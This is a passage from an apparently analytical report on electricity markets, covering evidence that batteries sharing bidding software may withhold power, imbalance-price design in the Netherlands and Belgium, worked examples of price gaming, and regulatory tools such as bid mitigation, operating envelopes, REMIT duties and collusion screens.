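A lower price reduces revenue for every battery that is selling, whichever software it uses. To test whether the software mattered, Eschenbaum built 500 sets of placebo groups from batteries that were near the margin in the same auctions but had different owners and different suppliers. The placebo groups had the same number of batteries as the real groups and about the same installed capacity. None of the 500 sets explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

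This is the strongest evidence in the study, because any drift of λ towards 1 would affect the placebo groups too. It also helps with a gap in the profit calculation, which includes an owner's batteries but not its other plants. An owner with a wind farm in the same region might hold back a battery because the farm gains from high prices. But that owner's bids should appear to protect the placebo batteries as much as the batteries that share its software.

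The match is imperfect because a battery's loss when the price falls depends on how much it is selling at the time, not on its installed capacity. If batteries with the same software were selling more than the placebo batteries, they could explain the bids better for that reason alone.

The evidence of withholding was strongest in bids changed in the last fifteen minutes before the auction, when forecasts are most accurate, and it disappeared for bids submitted more than an hour ahead. This makes hindsight a less likely explanation. A sale can look profitable afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it, but if that explained the result, the evidence should be strongest in bids submitted long before the auction.

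Owners may also have costs that the model leaves out, such as penalties in a private contract. The study calculates the hidden cost per MWh discharged that would explain the bids just as well as rivals' profits do. For Tesla, this cost was $16 in one range of market shares and $59 in another, but no cost was large enough in the other two. For Fluence, it was $8, $11, $15 and $28 in the four ranges.

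Eschenbaum compares these figures with a benchmark of about $11, the largest change in the estimated value of stored energy when the model's numerical settings were varied. The paper concludes that the hidden cost would have to exceed this benchmark in every range. But one of Fluence's figures is below the benchmark and another is about equal to it, so the case against Fluence's software is weaker. The benchmark also measures the model's precision, not the size of real contract penalties, which could well be larger.

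Another check estimates the weight that owners give to their own other batteries, which should be 1. The estimate was about 1 and substantially improved the fit, so the method can detect shared interests where they certainly exist. The check is weaker evidence that the method avoids false alarms, because λ rises to 1 so easily.

Some of the matches between batteries and software suppliers are only probable, and the study's data don't show whether a battery changed supplier during the period. Random matching errors would mostly hide a real effect. But inferring the software from the hardware could create a false effect, because batteries from the same manufacturer may share warranty terms and technical limits that make them hold back at the same times.

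Owners also choose their software, and firms with similar contracts or attitudes to risk may choose the same supplier. Comparing the same battery before and after it adopted a program would help separate these explanations, but autobidders were already widespread when the study began. Assad and colleagues, cited by AEMC staff, made this kind of comparison for petrol stations in Germany. They found that average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% in postcodes with only two stations. Their results are for pricing algorithms in general, not for stations that share a supplier.

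### What could produce the pattern

The study uses only bid data, so it can't show whether anyone at Tesla or Fluence intended the restraint, or what in the programs causes it. A program could bid this way without adding up its customers' profits.

Suppose five equal batteries use the same software and tend to lower their bids together, which cuts the price by $10. Each battery's bid accounts for $2 of the drop. A forecaster trained on past bids and prices could attribute the whole $10 to one battery's bid. The software would then hold back about as much power as if it gave full weight to the profits of the other four. Nobody has shown that either supplier's software makes this mistake, but it could produce a λ of 1 without any plan to collude.

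### A small cost so far

In the auctions where the test found an effect, the most profitable change to a single battery's bid would have lowered the price by a median of $1.28 per MWh and an average of $2.70. In the top tenth of cases, it would have lowered the price by more than $6. Eschenbaum multiplies these reductions by the region's demand and estimates that the restraint costs consumers $5.5 million a year. Batteries with Tesla's software account for $3.1 million of that, and those with Fluence's account for $2.4 million.

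This is small, at about 3 cents per MWh in a market that supplies roughly 200 million MWh a year. Batteries have probably saved consumers far more than that. According to Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’*, the Australian Energy Regulator found that wholesale prices fell at all times of day in 2025 and that growth in batteries and renewable energy had eased pressure on the market. Evening prices were still well above their pre-2022 level.

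The $5.5 million is a partial-equilibrium estimate, calculated by changing one battery's bid and assuming that nobody else reacts. If all the batteries using the same software stopped holding back, prices might fall further. But energy sold at 6 pm is no longer available at 8 pm, so higher prices later in the evening could offset part of the saving, and the calculation does not account for that.

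The battery fleet is also growing quickly. Batteries make up 46% of the 64 GW of projects waiting to connect, or about 29 GW, compared with the 6.64 GW in the study whose supplier is known. If the suppliers keep their market shares, the same behaviour would affect many more auctions.

The study excludes six days with long periods of extreme prices because they would have dominated the results, although withholding could be most profitable on such days. The findings therefore concern small increases on ordinary evenings and are not evidence that shared software causes price spikes.

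### The regulators' concerns and the suppliers' answers

AEMC staff warned about bidding programs in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion* in July 2024, four months after the AEMC ordered the disclosure of stored energy. The paper describes a market well suited to collusion. Every megawatt-hour is the same, the ten largest companies produced nearly 80% of the electricity in 2023, and firms can learn a lot about rivals' plans from public data. Since 2021, firms have also competed in 288 separately priced auctions a day, up from 48 settlement periods.

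The staff advised publishing only the data needed for efficient bidding, and warned against publishing data that could reveal a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity. This advice was unlikely to affect the disclosure. WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) reports that the AEMC published the advice only in September 2025, two months after the new data started to appear.

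The staff were mainly worried about programs that learn to anticipate and punish their rivals, as some have in simulations. They saw no easy response, because waiting for collusion to occur was unacceptable, detecting it might be too expensive, and banning the programs would give up their benefits. They recommended a working group with the competition and energy regulators.

By early 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator was consulting on whether firms should label bid changes made by an autobidder. Fluence objected that firms would label every change, since most bids combine a trader's settings with a program's calculations. The label would not identify the software's supplier, so it would not show which competitors used the same software. The federal government was also consulting on stricter rules against misconduct in energy markets, which Fluence called unnecessary.

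According to RenewEconomy's *Bad for consumers*, the regulator warned that some bid changes during high-price events might not be in consumers' interests, even if they were not "technically" against the rules.

Fluence told the regulator in March 2026 that algorithmic collusion "is not occurring" in Australia's main market. It said this five months before the August version of Eschenbaum's paper, so it was not replying to the test. Fluence argued that its optimiser differs from the pricing algorithms that worried AEMC staff because it has built-in limits. But these limits would not prevent withholding, because a battery that sells less power stays further below its rating and puts less wear on its cells.

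Fluence's other main argument is that human traders remain in charge. It cites several days of extreme prices in June 2025, when traders restricted the prices that many batteries could bid. Eschenbaum left out four such days that month, so traders' actions on those days can't explain the result. Human control may also vary between products. Tesla advertises that *Autobidder* can "autonomously monetise" a battery, with Tesla's own engineers overseeing performance.

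Fluence has continued to defend the software publicly. WattClarity's *automated bidding* lists an article in which Fluence's Matt Grover describes five common myths about algorithmic bidding, including that it threatens competition.

The regulator could investigate part of this dispute directly. Fluence itself notes that firms must record their reasons for changing bids, and that the regulator can ask for these records. For the auctions that Eschenbaum identified, the records might show whether a trader or the software held back the power.

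## Can better prices and information keep the agents in line?

A regulator can ask for the records behind a few suspicious bids, but a fleet of batteries makes thousands of decisions a day. Grid operators can instead leave each decision to the agents and change what they earn from it or the information they have when they make it.

### One price or two

The Dutch two-price rule, also called dual pricing, dates from 2001. European law makes a single imbalance price the default, so TenneT, the Dutch operator, had to justify the exception to the regulator in its *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing* (2021).

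Suppose the grid is short of power early in a quarter-hour and in surplus late in it, but short overall. The operator's upward bids cost €200 per MWh and its downward bids €20, and a firm's stored energy is worth €80 per MWh elsewhere. The table shows what a firm earns by deviating from its schedule by 1 MWh.

| Firm's deviation | Effect at that moment | Profit, single price of €200 | Profit, dual pricing |
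|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies 1 MWh early | Reduces the shortage | €120 | −€60 |
| Supplies 1 MWh late | Adds to the surplus | €120 | −€60 |
| Absorbs 1 MWh late | Reduces the surplus | −€120 | −€120 |
| None | None | €0 | €0 |

Settlement does not depend on timing within the quarter-hour, so the firm that helped and the firm that overshot get the same treatment. Both gain under the single price, but both lose money under dual pricing, where the best choice is to stay on schedule.

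TenneT saw a second danger in a single price. When the total for the period is close to zero, a small deviation can decide which price everyone gets. Firms with a surplus want the country to end the period short, so that they receive €200 instead of €20, and firms with a shortage want the opposite. Each group would adjust its output to push the total in its favor, and these opposing adjustments could cause swings. TenneT also considered setting the price at the midpoint, €110 in this example. That would give firms little reason to deviate, but the price wouldn't rise if a power plant failed halfway through the period.

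The drawback of dual pricing is that it discourages early help. At the start of a quarter-hour, a firm can't know whether the imbalance will reverse. If two prices apply with probability r, the firm in the first row can expect to earn

120(1 − r) − 60r = 120 − 180r.

TenneT aimed to keep two-price periods below 10%, and at that rate the firm expects a profit of €102. On extreme days the share has reached 75%, at which the firm expects a loss of €15. A firm that expects such a day should stay out, even if the grid needs its power in the first few minutes.

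Dual pricing also favours large portfolios. If one firm owns a wind farm with a surplus of 1 MWh and supplies a factory with a shortage of 1 MWh, its total deviation is zero and it pays nothing. If one firm owns the wind farm and another supplies the factory, the first receives €20 and the second pays €200. Some of the seven respondents to TenneT's consultation raised this point on behalf of smaller firms and those that own only wind or solar plants. TenneT replied that firms should bear the risk of their own imbalances, and that they can trade surpluses and shortages with each other after the event. Most respondents accepted that dual pricing was better than the alternatives.

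One proposal was to ignore small reversals, for example below 20 MW, so that a tiny activation in the last minute would no longer cancel the reward for helping earlier. TenneT was interested but saw no obvious way to choose the threshold.

Italy has moved in the opposite direction. According to Rivadossi (2026), it replaced dual pricing and hourly settlement with a single price for each quarter-hour in January 2025. ENTSO-E has until July 2027 to deliver its final assessment of whether Europe needs to harmonise these rules further.

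### Prices that depend on the local line

A car that starts charging when the country has too much power helps the national balance but may overload the local network. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, Dutch operators recorded unexpected peaks at several substations, some lasting hours. In *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing*, Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) name such passive balancing as one possible cause, along with forecast errors and reserves that TenneT activates without the local operator's knowledge.

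They propose that the local operator forecast power flows for the next two quarter-hours and warn firms in any area where it expects congestion. In those areas, a firm would no longer earn the imbalance price for a deviation that helps the national balance. One version of the proposal would pay it the day-ahead price instead, and the other would use dual pricing. The single price would still apply everywhere else.

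The test simulates fleets of electric cars on a real network in the northern Netherlands. The fleets optimise their charging using imperfect price forecasts and do not learn. On three summer days, night prices were sometimes so negative that firms earned money by consuming. The fleets all charged at once and overloaded the network's connection in five 15-minute periods. Both versions of the remedy prevented all five overloads. They reduced the firms' profits by 8%, compared with 16% when the less attractive prices also applied in the uncongested area.

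The results for a full year are much weaker. The single price led to overloads in 344 quarter-hours. The day-ahead version prevented 41 of them and dual pricing prevented 52, or about 15%. Profits fell by less than 2%, which Nguyen and colleagues consider acceptable. Most of the overloads may have remained partly because losing a reward doesn't always make a deviation unprofitable. Under dual pricing, the simulated fleets could sometimes charge their cars with extra power at a price of zero.

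The rule also ignores which way the power is flowing. If an area has too much solar power and its line is full of exports, extra charging relieves the line. When the country also has a surplus, that charging helps with both problems, but the rule removes the reward for it. A locational price like those in US markets would fall in such an area and encourage people to use more power there.

Firms would also have to submit a separate schedule for each area. Forecast errors that now cancel out across the country would then count separately, and firms in congested areas would earn less than others for the same action.

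### Forecasts that allow for the response

Belgium publishes an estimate of the imbalance price every minute, based on the quarter-hour so far. If the grid has had a surplus for eight minutes and then becomes short, the estimate stays low until the average imbalance changes sign, and then it jumps. By then, a battery owner who relied on the low price may have charged when the grid needed power. The estimate also doesn't account for how firms will respond to it.

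In *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues (2024) tested a look-ahead planning technique best known from programs that play Go and chess. Each point in the tree is a possible state of the grid, and each branch is a price the operator could publish in that minute.

The program uses a model of the grid to work out where a branch leads. A neural network forecasts what the imbalance would be if nobody responded to the published prices, and four simulated batteries then add their response. Each battery learned through reinforcement learning on historical data to maximise its own profit, but did not keep learning during the test.

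The program runs 200 simulations before it publishes each price. A simulation starts from the current state s and follows the branch a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + α √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is this price's average score so far, N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried that price there. The first term is larger for prices that have scored well, and the second is larger for prices the program has rarely tried. After 100 visits, a price tried once gets a bonus of 5α, while one tried 49 times gets only 0.2α. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds new branches. It scores the published prices by how close they are to the final price that the model predicts, then updates the averages along the path. The search takes about ten seconds on a laptop.

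The table compares the two methods on ten days from 2023 under ideal conditions, in which the program had perfect information about the future imbalance and how the batteries would respond. Errors are averages in euros per MWh. Reversals are the number of times per quarter-hour that the grid switched between shortage and surplus.

| Batteries responding | Error, Belgian method | Error, tree search | Reduction in error | Reversals, Belgian method | Reversals, tree search |
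|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.47 | 18.68 | 16.9% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 60 MW | 23.54 | 18.83 | 20.0% | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 125 MW | 23.14 | 18.62 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 250 MW | 22.69 | 18.05 | 20.4% | 1.57 | 0.75 |

In a more realistic test with 125 MW of batteries, the program had to forecast the imbalance, and the improvement fell to 12.8%. It still had correct information about how the batteries would respond. Pavirani and colleagues then gave it wrong information about the response. Getting the size wrong made little difference, but the error rose sharply when the information indicated that the batteries would discharge and they charged instead.

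Most of the gain in accuracy comes from forecasting the imbalance, because the error falls by 16.9% even with no batteries. Anticipating how batteries will respond matters more for stability. With 250 MW of batteries, it cut reversals by about half, although the average size of the imbalance fell by less than 1%. The method also seems to make some larger mistakes. Its mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was higher than the Belgian method's in every case except 250 MW.

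An operator could publish whichever price produces the most useful response, but that price may be a less accurate forecast of the final one. When Pavirani and colleagues gave the program a second goal of reducing the imbalance, the imbalance shrank by 2.8% but the price error grew by 14%. When reducing the imbalance was the only goal, the average error almost tripled, to €53. Firms pay or receive the final price, so they would probably learn to ignore published prices that regularly misled them.

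### When everyone sees the same price

Sometimes no price forecast can be accurate, because batteries respond to the forecast and change the price. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short, and batteries totalling 200 MW all discharge if the published price is above €100. The final price will be €200 if the grid stays short and €20 if it ends up in surplus. If the operator publishes €200, every battery discharges, the grid has a surplus and the price is €20. If it publishes €20, no battery discharges, the grid stays short and the price is €200.

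The problem disappears if the batteries differ. If half of them respond only to prices above €90 and the other half only to prices above €130, the operator can publish €110. The first half then closes the gap exactly, and the price settles at €110, the midpoint of the two bids. Pavirani and colleagues chose learning batteries partly because they respond more gradually than batteries that are always fully on or off. This may have made them easier to steer than the threshold-following batteries on Bruninx and colleagues' simulated Belgian grid.

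Even with the gradual batteries, the average imbalance began to grow once the response passed about 250 MW, with either publication method. Each firm can tell from the price that the grid needs power, but not which firms should supply it.

Market participants nevertheless want more data sooner. Eurelectric (2026), which represents the European electricity industry, calls for publishing imbalance prices in near-real time. Energiforsk's *Study on publication of price information for balancing markets* (2026) reports that the Swedish Electricity Market Inquiry has proposed faster publication in Sweden. In TenneT's consultation, firms asked for a shorter publication delay so that they could stop responding sooner, but the data would still reach them all at the same moment. In Australia, batteries with the same software changed their bids more in step after stored energy data was disclosed.

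### Gaming the imbalance price

A price rule should also work when agents look for ways to exploit it. *Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi, Bruninx and colleagues, 2025) shows how a 10 MW battery could exploit the price rules in both Belgium and the Netherlands. A few minutes can determine the price for a whole quarter-hour, while the battery's owner is paid for its total energy over that period. The battery can therefore worsen the imbalance in the minutes that set the price and reduce it during the rest of the quarter-hour.

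Suppose the grid is 95 MW short for 15 minutes. The operator has 100 MW of bids at €200 per MWh, the next bid costs €500 per MWh, and the most expensive bid it activates sets the price for the full 15 minutes. A 10 MW battery that discharges throughout delivers 2.5 MWh and receives €500. If it charges for the first minute instead, the shortage reaches 105 MW and the operator has to activate the €500 bid. The battery then discharges for 14 minutes, delivering only 2.17 MWh net but receiving €1,083. The firms responsible for the original shortage pay an extra €7,125.

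Over the quarter-hour, the battery reduced the shortage and stayed within its rating. Dual pricing didn't apply, because the operator called only for extra power. In the Dutch case that Karimi Madahi and colleagues study, the battery also plans its actions to avoid dual pricing.

The modelled battery is an optimiser with perfect foresight, so the results show what is possible rather than what firms do. A real firm would lose money if it charged at the wrong moment. But a learning agent could discover the same strategy by trial and error, without anyone intending to manipulate the price.

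Karimi Madahi and colleagues suggest settling every five minutes, among other remedies. In the example, the battery would then have to charge for a minute in each of three periods to keep the price at €500. It would receive €750, so its gain from gaming would fall from €583 to €250. TenneT had rejected five-minute settlement in 2021. It argued that the operator has 15 minutes to restore the balance, so a shorter period would shift part of that duty to firms. It also argued that firms would find it hard to trade in five-minute blocks.

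Elia's *“Real-time price” design note II* (2025) reports that in 8% of quarter-hours in 2023, Belgium's imbalance price did not reflect average conditions during the period. Elia, the grid operator, wants to correct this and to discourage swings within the quarter-hour, but found no formula that met all five of its aims. Its test plan for the new formulas includes "self-learning bots" that practise passive balancing, which seems a sensible way to look for loopholes before real agents find them.

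### Under-reporting demand

Firms can also profit by buying too little in one market to raise the price in another. Suppose the real-time market can supply 20 MWh at €60 per MWh, which is also the day-ahead price, and anything more costs €200 per MWh. Ordinary forecast errors will require 15 MWh. A firm that owns 12 of the 20 cheap MWh buys 10 MWh less than it needs in the day-ahead market. The real-time market then has to supply 25 MWh, so the price rises to €200. The firm pays €1,400 extra for its missing energy but earns €1,680 above cost on its own generation, a net gain of €280. A firm with no generation would lose €1,400 by doing the same.

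Koumpis, Kar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* that competition solves only part of this problem. As the number of buyers n grows, the most that consumers without generation could gain by under-reporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the possible gain for buyers that also own real-time generation never falls below a fixed amount, however many others join.

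Their remedy is a penalty based on forecasts. The operator forecasts the real-time imbalance twice, once using everyone's reports and once leaving out one participant's. It later compares both forecasts with the actual imbalance, and the participant pays more if its report made the forecast worse. The penalty uses a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The calculation needs only total consumption, because the day-ahead operator can't see what each participant used.

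A stronger penalty deters more under-reporting, but it also costs honest participants more when their demand differs from the average. Koumpis and colleagues calculate a penalty that balances under-reporting against the cost to honest participants, and prove that both shrink as the market grows. They tested the penalty in simulations and on market data from which they had inferred participants' behavior, but not on real firms responding to it.

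They also present data from three European countries where day-ahead sales regularly fell short of consumption, especially overnight and in the evening. They argue that the gap is too one-sided and persistent to be a forecasting error. But buyers may also have bought power through private contracts or later trades, so the gap doesn't prove that they under-reported their demand.

### Penalties for holding back power

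An operator could try similar penalties against learned collusion. In *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, Zhang (2023) trained Q-learning agents that restricted output and raised prices, then tried four remedies. Adding an agent that tried to maximise the whole market's welfare did not work, and neither did limiting battery and output capacity. Taxes and a scheme of rewards and punishments looked more promising, improving welfare in both Zhang's simplified market and the one designed by Abada and Lambin.

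Capacity limits on each agent, like a battery's rating, do not stop an owner from selling too little. In the earlier example, the owner of 150 MW of batteries discharges only 100 MW to keep the price at €100.

A penalty of €100 for every megawatt-hour held back would remove the incentive to withhold. The owner would earn €5,000 an hour after the penalty by selling 100 MW, and €7,500 with no penalty by selling all 150 MW. But operators have no clear test for withholding, so the penalty might also push owners to drain batteries they were right to save.

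Zhang's undergraduate thesis uses two simple simulated markets, so it is only a first indication that such schemes work against learning bidders. The result fits the theory, though, because a tax or penalty changes which bid is most profitable, while a capacity limit often doesn't.

### Charging agents for the costs they impose

In principle, one pricing rule would cover all these cases. If every agent paid exactly the cost its actions imposed on others and received the full value of any help it gave, whatever was profitable for the agent would also be good for the grid. This would hold whether the agent learned, optimised or followed a fixed rule.

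One obstacle is that averaging over 15 minutes can reward batteries for making an imbalance worse. In the earlier example, 200 MW of batteries respond two minutes late to a 100 MW shortage, and each battery discharges only during the seven minutes when the grid is in surplus. At the prices in the first table, a 5 MW battery still makes a profit of about €70, because the quarter-hour as a whole is slightly short. If the operator settled every minute separately, the same battery would lose about €35.

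But minute-by-minute prices would not remove the delay. The owner would lose money because of a surplus that the published data did not yet show. Some owners would improve their forecasts. Others might stop responding altogether, and the grid would lose the 100 MW it needed as well as the 100 MW surplus.

Rare events are the hardest to price. Suppose a battery owner can earn €500 every evening by selling the last of the charge, but on one evening in 2,000 a power plant fails and the empty battery causes €2 million of damage. If the owner had to pay for that damage, selling would cost an average of €1,000 an evening, so the owner should keep the charge. But there is an 83% chance that a year of results includes no such failure, and a program that learns from such a year will learn to sell.

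An owner who knows how likely a failure is may sell too, because a company with assets of €500,000 can't pay more than that, which makes its expected loss only €250 an evening. The operator could instead charge the owner €1,000 every evening that the battery is empty, and a learning program would soon respond to the charge. But somebody would have to estimate how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do, and check every evening which batteries are empty.

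## What can a central operator or regulator do that prices cannot?

An operator who knows roughly how often power plants fail can order some of the batteries to stay full instead of turning that knowledge into a daily fee for empty ones. Each agent then doesn't have to learn about rare events from its own profits, but somebody must know enough about the whole grid to give the right order.

### Dispatch that allows for an outage

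Suppose a town uses 160 MW. A nearby plant can supply it for €80 per MWh. A distant plant can do so for €20, over two identical lines that carry up to 100 MW each. The cheapest plan is for the distant plant to supply everything, with 80 MW on each line. Both lines are within their limits, but if one fails, the other almost instantly has to carry all 160 MW.

Operators therefore plan for the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator, a standard called N-1. For every line l and every other line k that might fail, the plan must satisfy

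fₗ + dₗₖ fₖ ≤ Fₗ.

fₗ and fₖ are the flows on lines l and k before line k fails, dₗₖ is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l, and Fₗ is the most line l can carry. If one of two identical lines fails, its whole flow moves to the other, so each may carry only 50 MW. The distant plant then supplies 100 MW and the nearby one 60 MW, which costs €6,800 an hour instead of €3,200. A grid with 1,000 lines needs about a million such checks for every plan.

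Neither plant's owner could work out this limit from one plant's data. In US markets, the same calculation also produces the locational prices, which in this example are €20 at the distant plant and €80 in the town. Central dispatch and market prices are therefore not really alternatives here, because the limit protects the line and the prices show what that protection costs.

A battery in the town could make the protection cheaper. If a line can carry 160 MW for ten minutes without damage, the operator can run the cheap plan and discharge 60 MW from the battery only if a line fails. This saves €3,600 an hour, but the battery must be charged when the failure happens. That is why operators want state-of-charge rules.

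Operators also make mistakes. On 8 September 2011, a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona went out of service, and within 11 minutes about 2.7 million customers in the southwestern United States and Mexico had lost power. A joint inquiry by the regulator FERC and the standards body NERC found that operators were not running the grid in an N-1 secure state that day. It blamed weak planning and poor awareness of real-time conditions, including those on neighbouring networks.

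Even a correct N-1 plan covers only the failures on the operator's list. The data centres in Virginia that disconnected together were hundreds of separate machines, so a list of single-element failures would not have included that event.

### Replacing a bid

A seller can gain market power for just an hour, when demand is high or a transmission line reaches capacity, and a fine two years later doesn't help those who bought power in that hour. Six US grid operators therefore use software that checks bids before setting the price. New York's operator introduced the method in 1999, and others followed after California's crisis of 2000, when manipulation raised prices by as much as 500%.

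In New England, the software first tests whether a supplier is pivotal, meaning that the market can't meet demand without it. The software divides the capacity of all the other suppliers by demand, and a result below 1 means the supplier is pivotal. In the earlier auction, two 60 MW plants each cost €20 per MWh to run, demand is 100 MW, and Plant A bids €4,000. Plant A's result is 60/100, or 0.6, so it is pivotal. New York's software tests for congestion instead.

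If the first test finds a problem, the software compares the bid with a reference level, an estimate of what the plant would bid under competition. The operator derives this estimate from the plant's costs, its earlier accepted bids or past market prices. Suppose Plant A's reference level is €20 and the operator tolerates bids up to €50 above it, so the limit is €70. A bid of €4,000 exceeds that limit, so the software then calculates whether the bid changed the market price significantly. It did, so the software replaces the bid with the €20 reference level.

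The rule discourages excessive bids because the replacement is lower than the highest bid the operator would have tolerated. At €20, Plant A earns nothing above its running cost. If it had bid €70, the bid would have passed and the plant would have earned €2,000. Buyers would then have paid €7,000 for the hour, much less than €400,000 but still 3.5 times the competitive cost.

When demand falls to 50 MW, either plant can meet it alone, the index rises to 1.2, and the software checks no bids. It would therefore miss two plants that had learned to hold the price at €4,000 by punishing undercutting, so this remedy works against market power but not against tacit collusion.

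*Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets* provides good evidence on whether real firms respond to the bid limit, using bids from New York and New England in 2018 and 2019. It compares hours just above the cutoff of the first test with hours just below it. Conditions in the two groups are nearly the same, but the bid limit applies in only one, so a difference in bids should be the effect of the limit.

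About 30–40% of the bidders analysed lowered their highest bids when the limit applied, typically by $4–5 per MWh in New England and $9–10 in New York. Market prices were around $30 at the time. Across each market as a whole, however, the estimated effect was only $1–2 and not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the tolerances are too loose. Operators have not changed them since the early 2000s, and nobody had previously tested them against data. In a simulation, tighter tolerances saved buyers between $350,000 and $980,000 in each hour when the software replaced bids, which happened in fewer than 33 hours a year.

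The bids are anonymous, so it is unclear how many came from software that learns. A learning bidder should easily find the €70 limit by trial and error, and might also find a way to raise it. In two laboratory experiments that the paper cites, human participants inflated their reference levels. If an operator calculated the level only from recent accepted bids, Plant A could bid €70 until its reference level was €70, and then bid €120.

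Reference levels are also harder to set for batteries than for gas plants, because the value of stored energy depends on later prices.

### Limits that follow the state of the network

Dutch aggregators, companies that control many household batteries, charge and discharge them in response to the national imbalance price. Local network operators can't predict how many batteries will respond, and fear that the batteries will overload neighbourhood transformers. The operators have proposed banning this use of batteries during fixed peak hours, according to *Enabling aggregators to deploy battery capacity for congestion management* (Walsh, 2025).

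Some Australian network companies use a dynamic operating envelope instead. They estimate the local network's spare capacity, divide it among the connected devices and send each device its current limits. In South Australia, new solar households can choose between a fixed export limit of 1.5 kW and one that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW.

Suppose a transformer can carry 400 kW and serves 50 homes with 5 kW batteries. The table compares how fast each battery may charge under a ban that covers the early evening and under an envelope that shares the spare capacity equally. In the last row, another 30 homes have bought batteries.

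| Time | Other demand | Ban | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, 6 pm | 300 kW | 0 kW | 2 kW |
| Summer, 6 pm | 150 kW | 0 kW | 5 kW |
| 2 am, 80 batteries | 50 kW | 5 kW | 4.4 kW |

The ban wastes capacity on summer evenings and allows an overload of 50 kW at night, because nobody expected a peak at 2 am. It also stops batteries from discharging at 6 pm in winter, when discharging would relieve the transformer. Its advantage is that the network company needs no measurements and no connection to the batteries.

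An envelope, like an hourly share of the 40 MW line, limits each agent separately, and it protects the network only if all the limits add up correctly. Whether they do depends on the network company's model. On a long line, the company also has to consider voltage, which may mean tighter limits for the homes at the far end.

All 50 batteries could switch together from full discharge to full charge within seconds and stay within their envelopes. The envelopes protect the transformer, but they do not prevent a national overshoot.

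Loss of communication is a further risk. A South Australian system that loses its connection falls back to the lowest export limit. This is sensible for one house, but if 100,000 systems were each exporting 5 kW and all lost contact at noon, their fallback to 1.5 kW would remove 350 MW from the grid.

Walsh compares four alternatives to the Dutch ban: local prices, network charges that vary with congestion, capacity limits that apply only during congestion, and local flexibility markets, in which the network company pays battery owners to hold back when and where it needs them to. The flexibility market ranks highest, partly because it compensates owners. The Netherlands already has such a market, GOPACS, for its higher-voltage networks, but its minimum bid of 1 MW is far too large for one household.

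The comparison is qualitative, with ratings of high, medium or low. Walsh wrote it at Frank Energie, an aggregator that would lose income under the ban. A flexibility market also gives aggregators a reason to create the problem they are paid to solve. If a company expects €50 for cancelling a plan to charge, it has an incentive to make such plans even when it doesn't need the energy. An envelope avoids this because nobody earns money from a limit.

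Prices alone have done poorly at this task, preventing at most 15% of the overloads in the year-long Dutch simulation of electric cars.

### Random delays

Britain's 2021 rules for electric car chargers set default charging hours without requiring a network model or a connection. The defaults on new home and workplace chargers avoid the weekday peaks, one of which ends at 10 pm. On their own, these defaults would create a new problem, because every waiting car would start charging at 10 pm.

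The rules therefore require each charger to wait for a random time, normally up to 10 minutes, before it starts or changes its charging rate. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW started without this delay, demand would jump by 700 MW within seconds. Spreading the starts over 10 minutes limits the rise to about 70 MW a minute, which automatic reserves can follow much more easily. Chargers must also support random delays of up to 30 minutes, which would reduce the rise to about 23 MW a minute.

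This is a per-agent constraint designed with the total in mind, like the spread of cut-off frequencies that replaced Germany's single setting of 50.2 Hz. It works whether a fixed timer or a learning program chose 10 pm. But it changes only how quickly the demand arrives. After 10 minutes, the grid still has to supply all 700 MW, and a local transformer may still be overloaded.

A random delay would also work poorly for fast balancing. If a shortage lasted five minutes, half of the devices would respond after it ended.

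### Duties on firms that trade by algorithm

In 2024, the EU revised REMIT, its regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets. A firm now has specific duties if a computer program sets details of its orders, such as timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. These duties apply whether the program follows fixed rules, optimises or learns.

REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy trading, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, set appropriate trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and plan for failures. Firms must tell the regulator that they trade this way, and the regulator can ask for details of their strategies, limits and tests. The EU's rules for financial trading also require a stop function that can cancel all of a firm's open orders at once. REMIT's article on algorithms doesn't mention a stop function, although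 having one would be an obvious way to meet its requirements.

All of these duties constrain each agent separately. They suit cases where one program goes wrong alone, for example by offering 1,000 MW from a 100 MW battery, but are less useful when each program acts reasonably and the combination causes harm. A test against last year's prices does not show how a program will behave when five others have learned to respond to it. Even a stop function can cause trouble if many firms buy software from one supplier and all stop it during the evening peak.

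The duties also apply to trading. Passive balancing, in which a program changes a battery's output in response to the imbalance price, appears to fall outside them because the program places no order.

Other parts of REMIT cover the market as a whole. Exchanges must report suspicious orders, and ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, collects orders and trades from across the EU. National regulators investigate and impose fines, and since REMIT was revised, ACER can investigate cross-border cases. This surveillance lets regulators compare firms with one another, but it is slow. Germany's regulator took until 2021 to fine two traders for their conduct in June 2019.

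### Screening for collusion

Regulators can't investigate every high price, so many use screens, which are simple statistical tests that pick out markets or firms for a closer look. Structural screens check for conditions that make collusion easy, such as having few sellers who meet often and can see each other's bids. *Screening for Collusion in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2023) points out that electricity markets often have these features, so a structural screen would flag many of them.

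Behavioural screens flag conduct that competition would not explain, such as a price rise without a rise in costs, prices that vary unusually little, bids that move together, or market shares that hardly change. In a study of Swiss construction cartels, two of the most useful signs were how little the bids varied and how large the gap was between the two lowest.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a price forecast that several batteries share. When collusion is rare, even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose firms collude in 10 out of 1,000 cases, and a screen flags 90% of those and 5% of the competitive cases. It then flags 9 collusive cases and about 50 competitive ones, so fewer than one in six flagged cases involves collusion.

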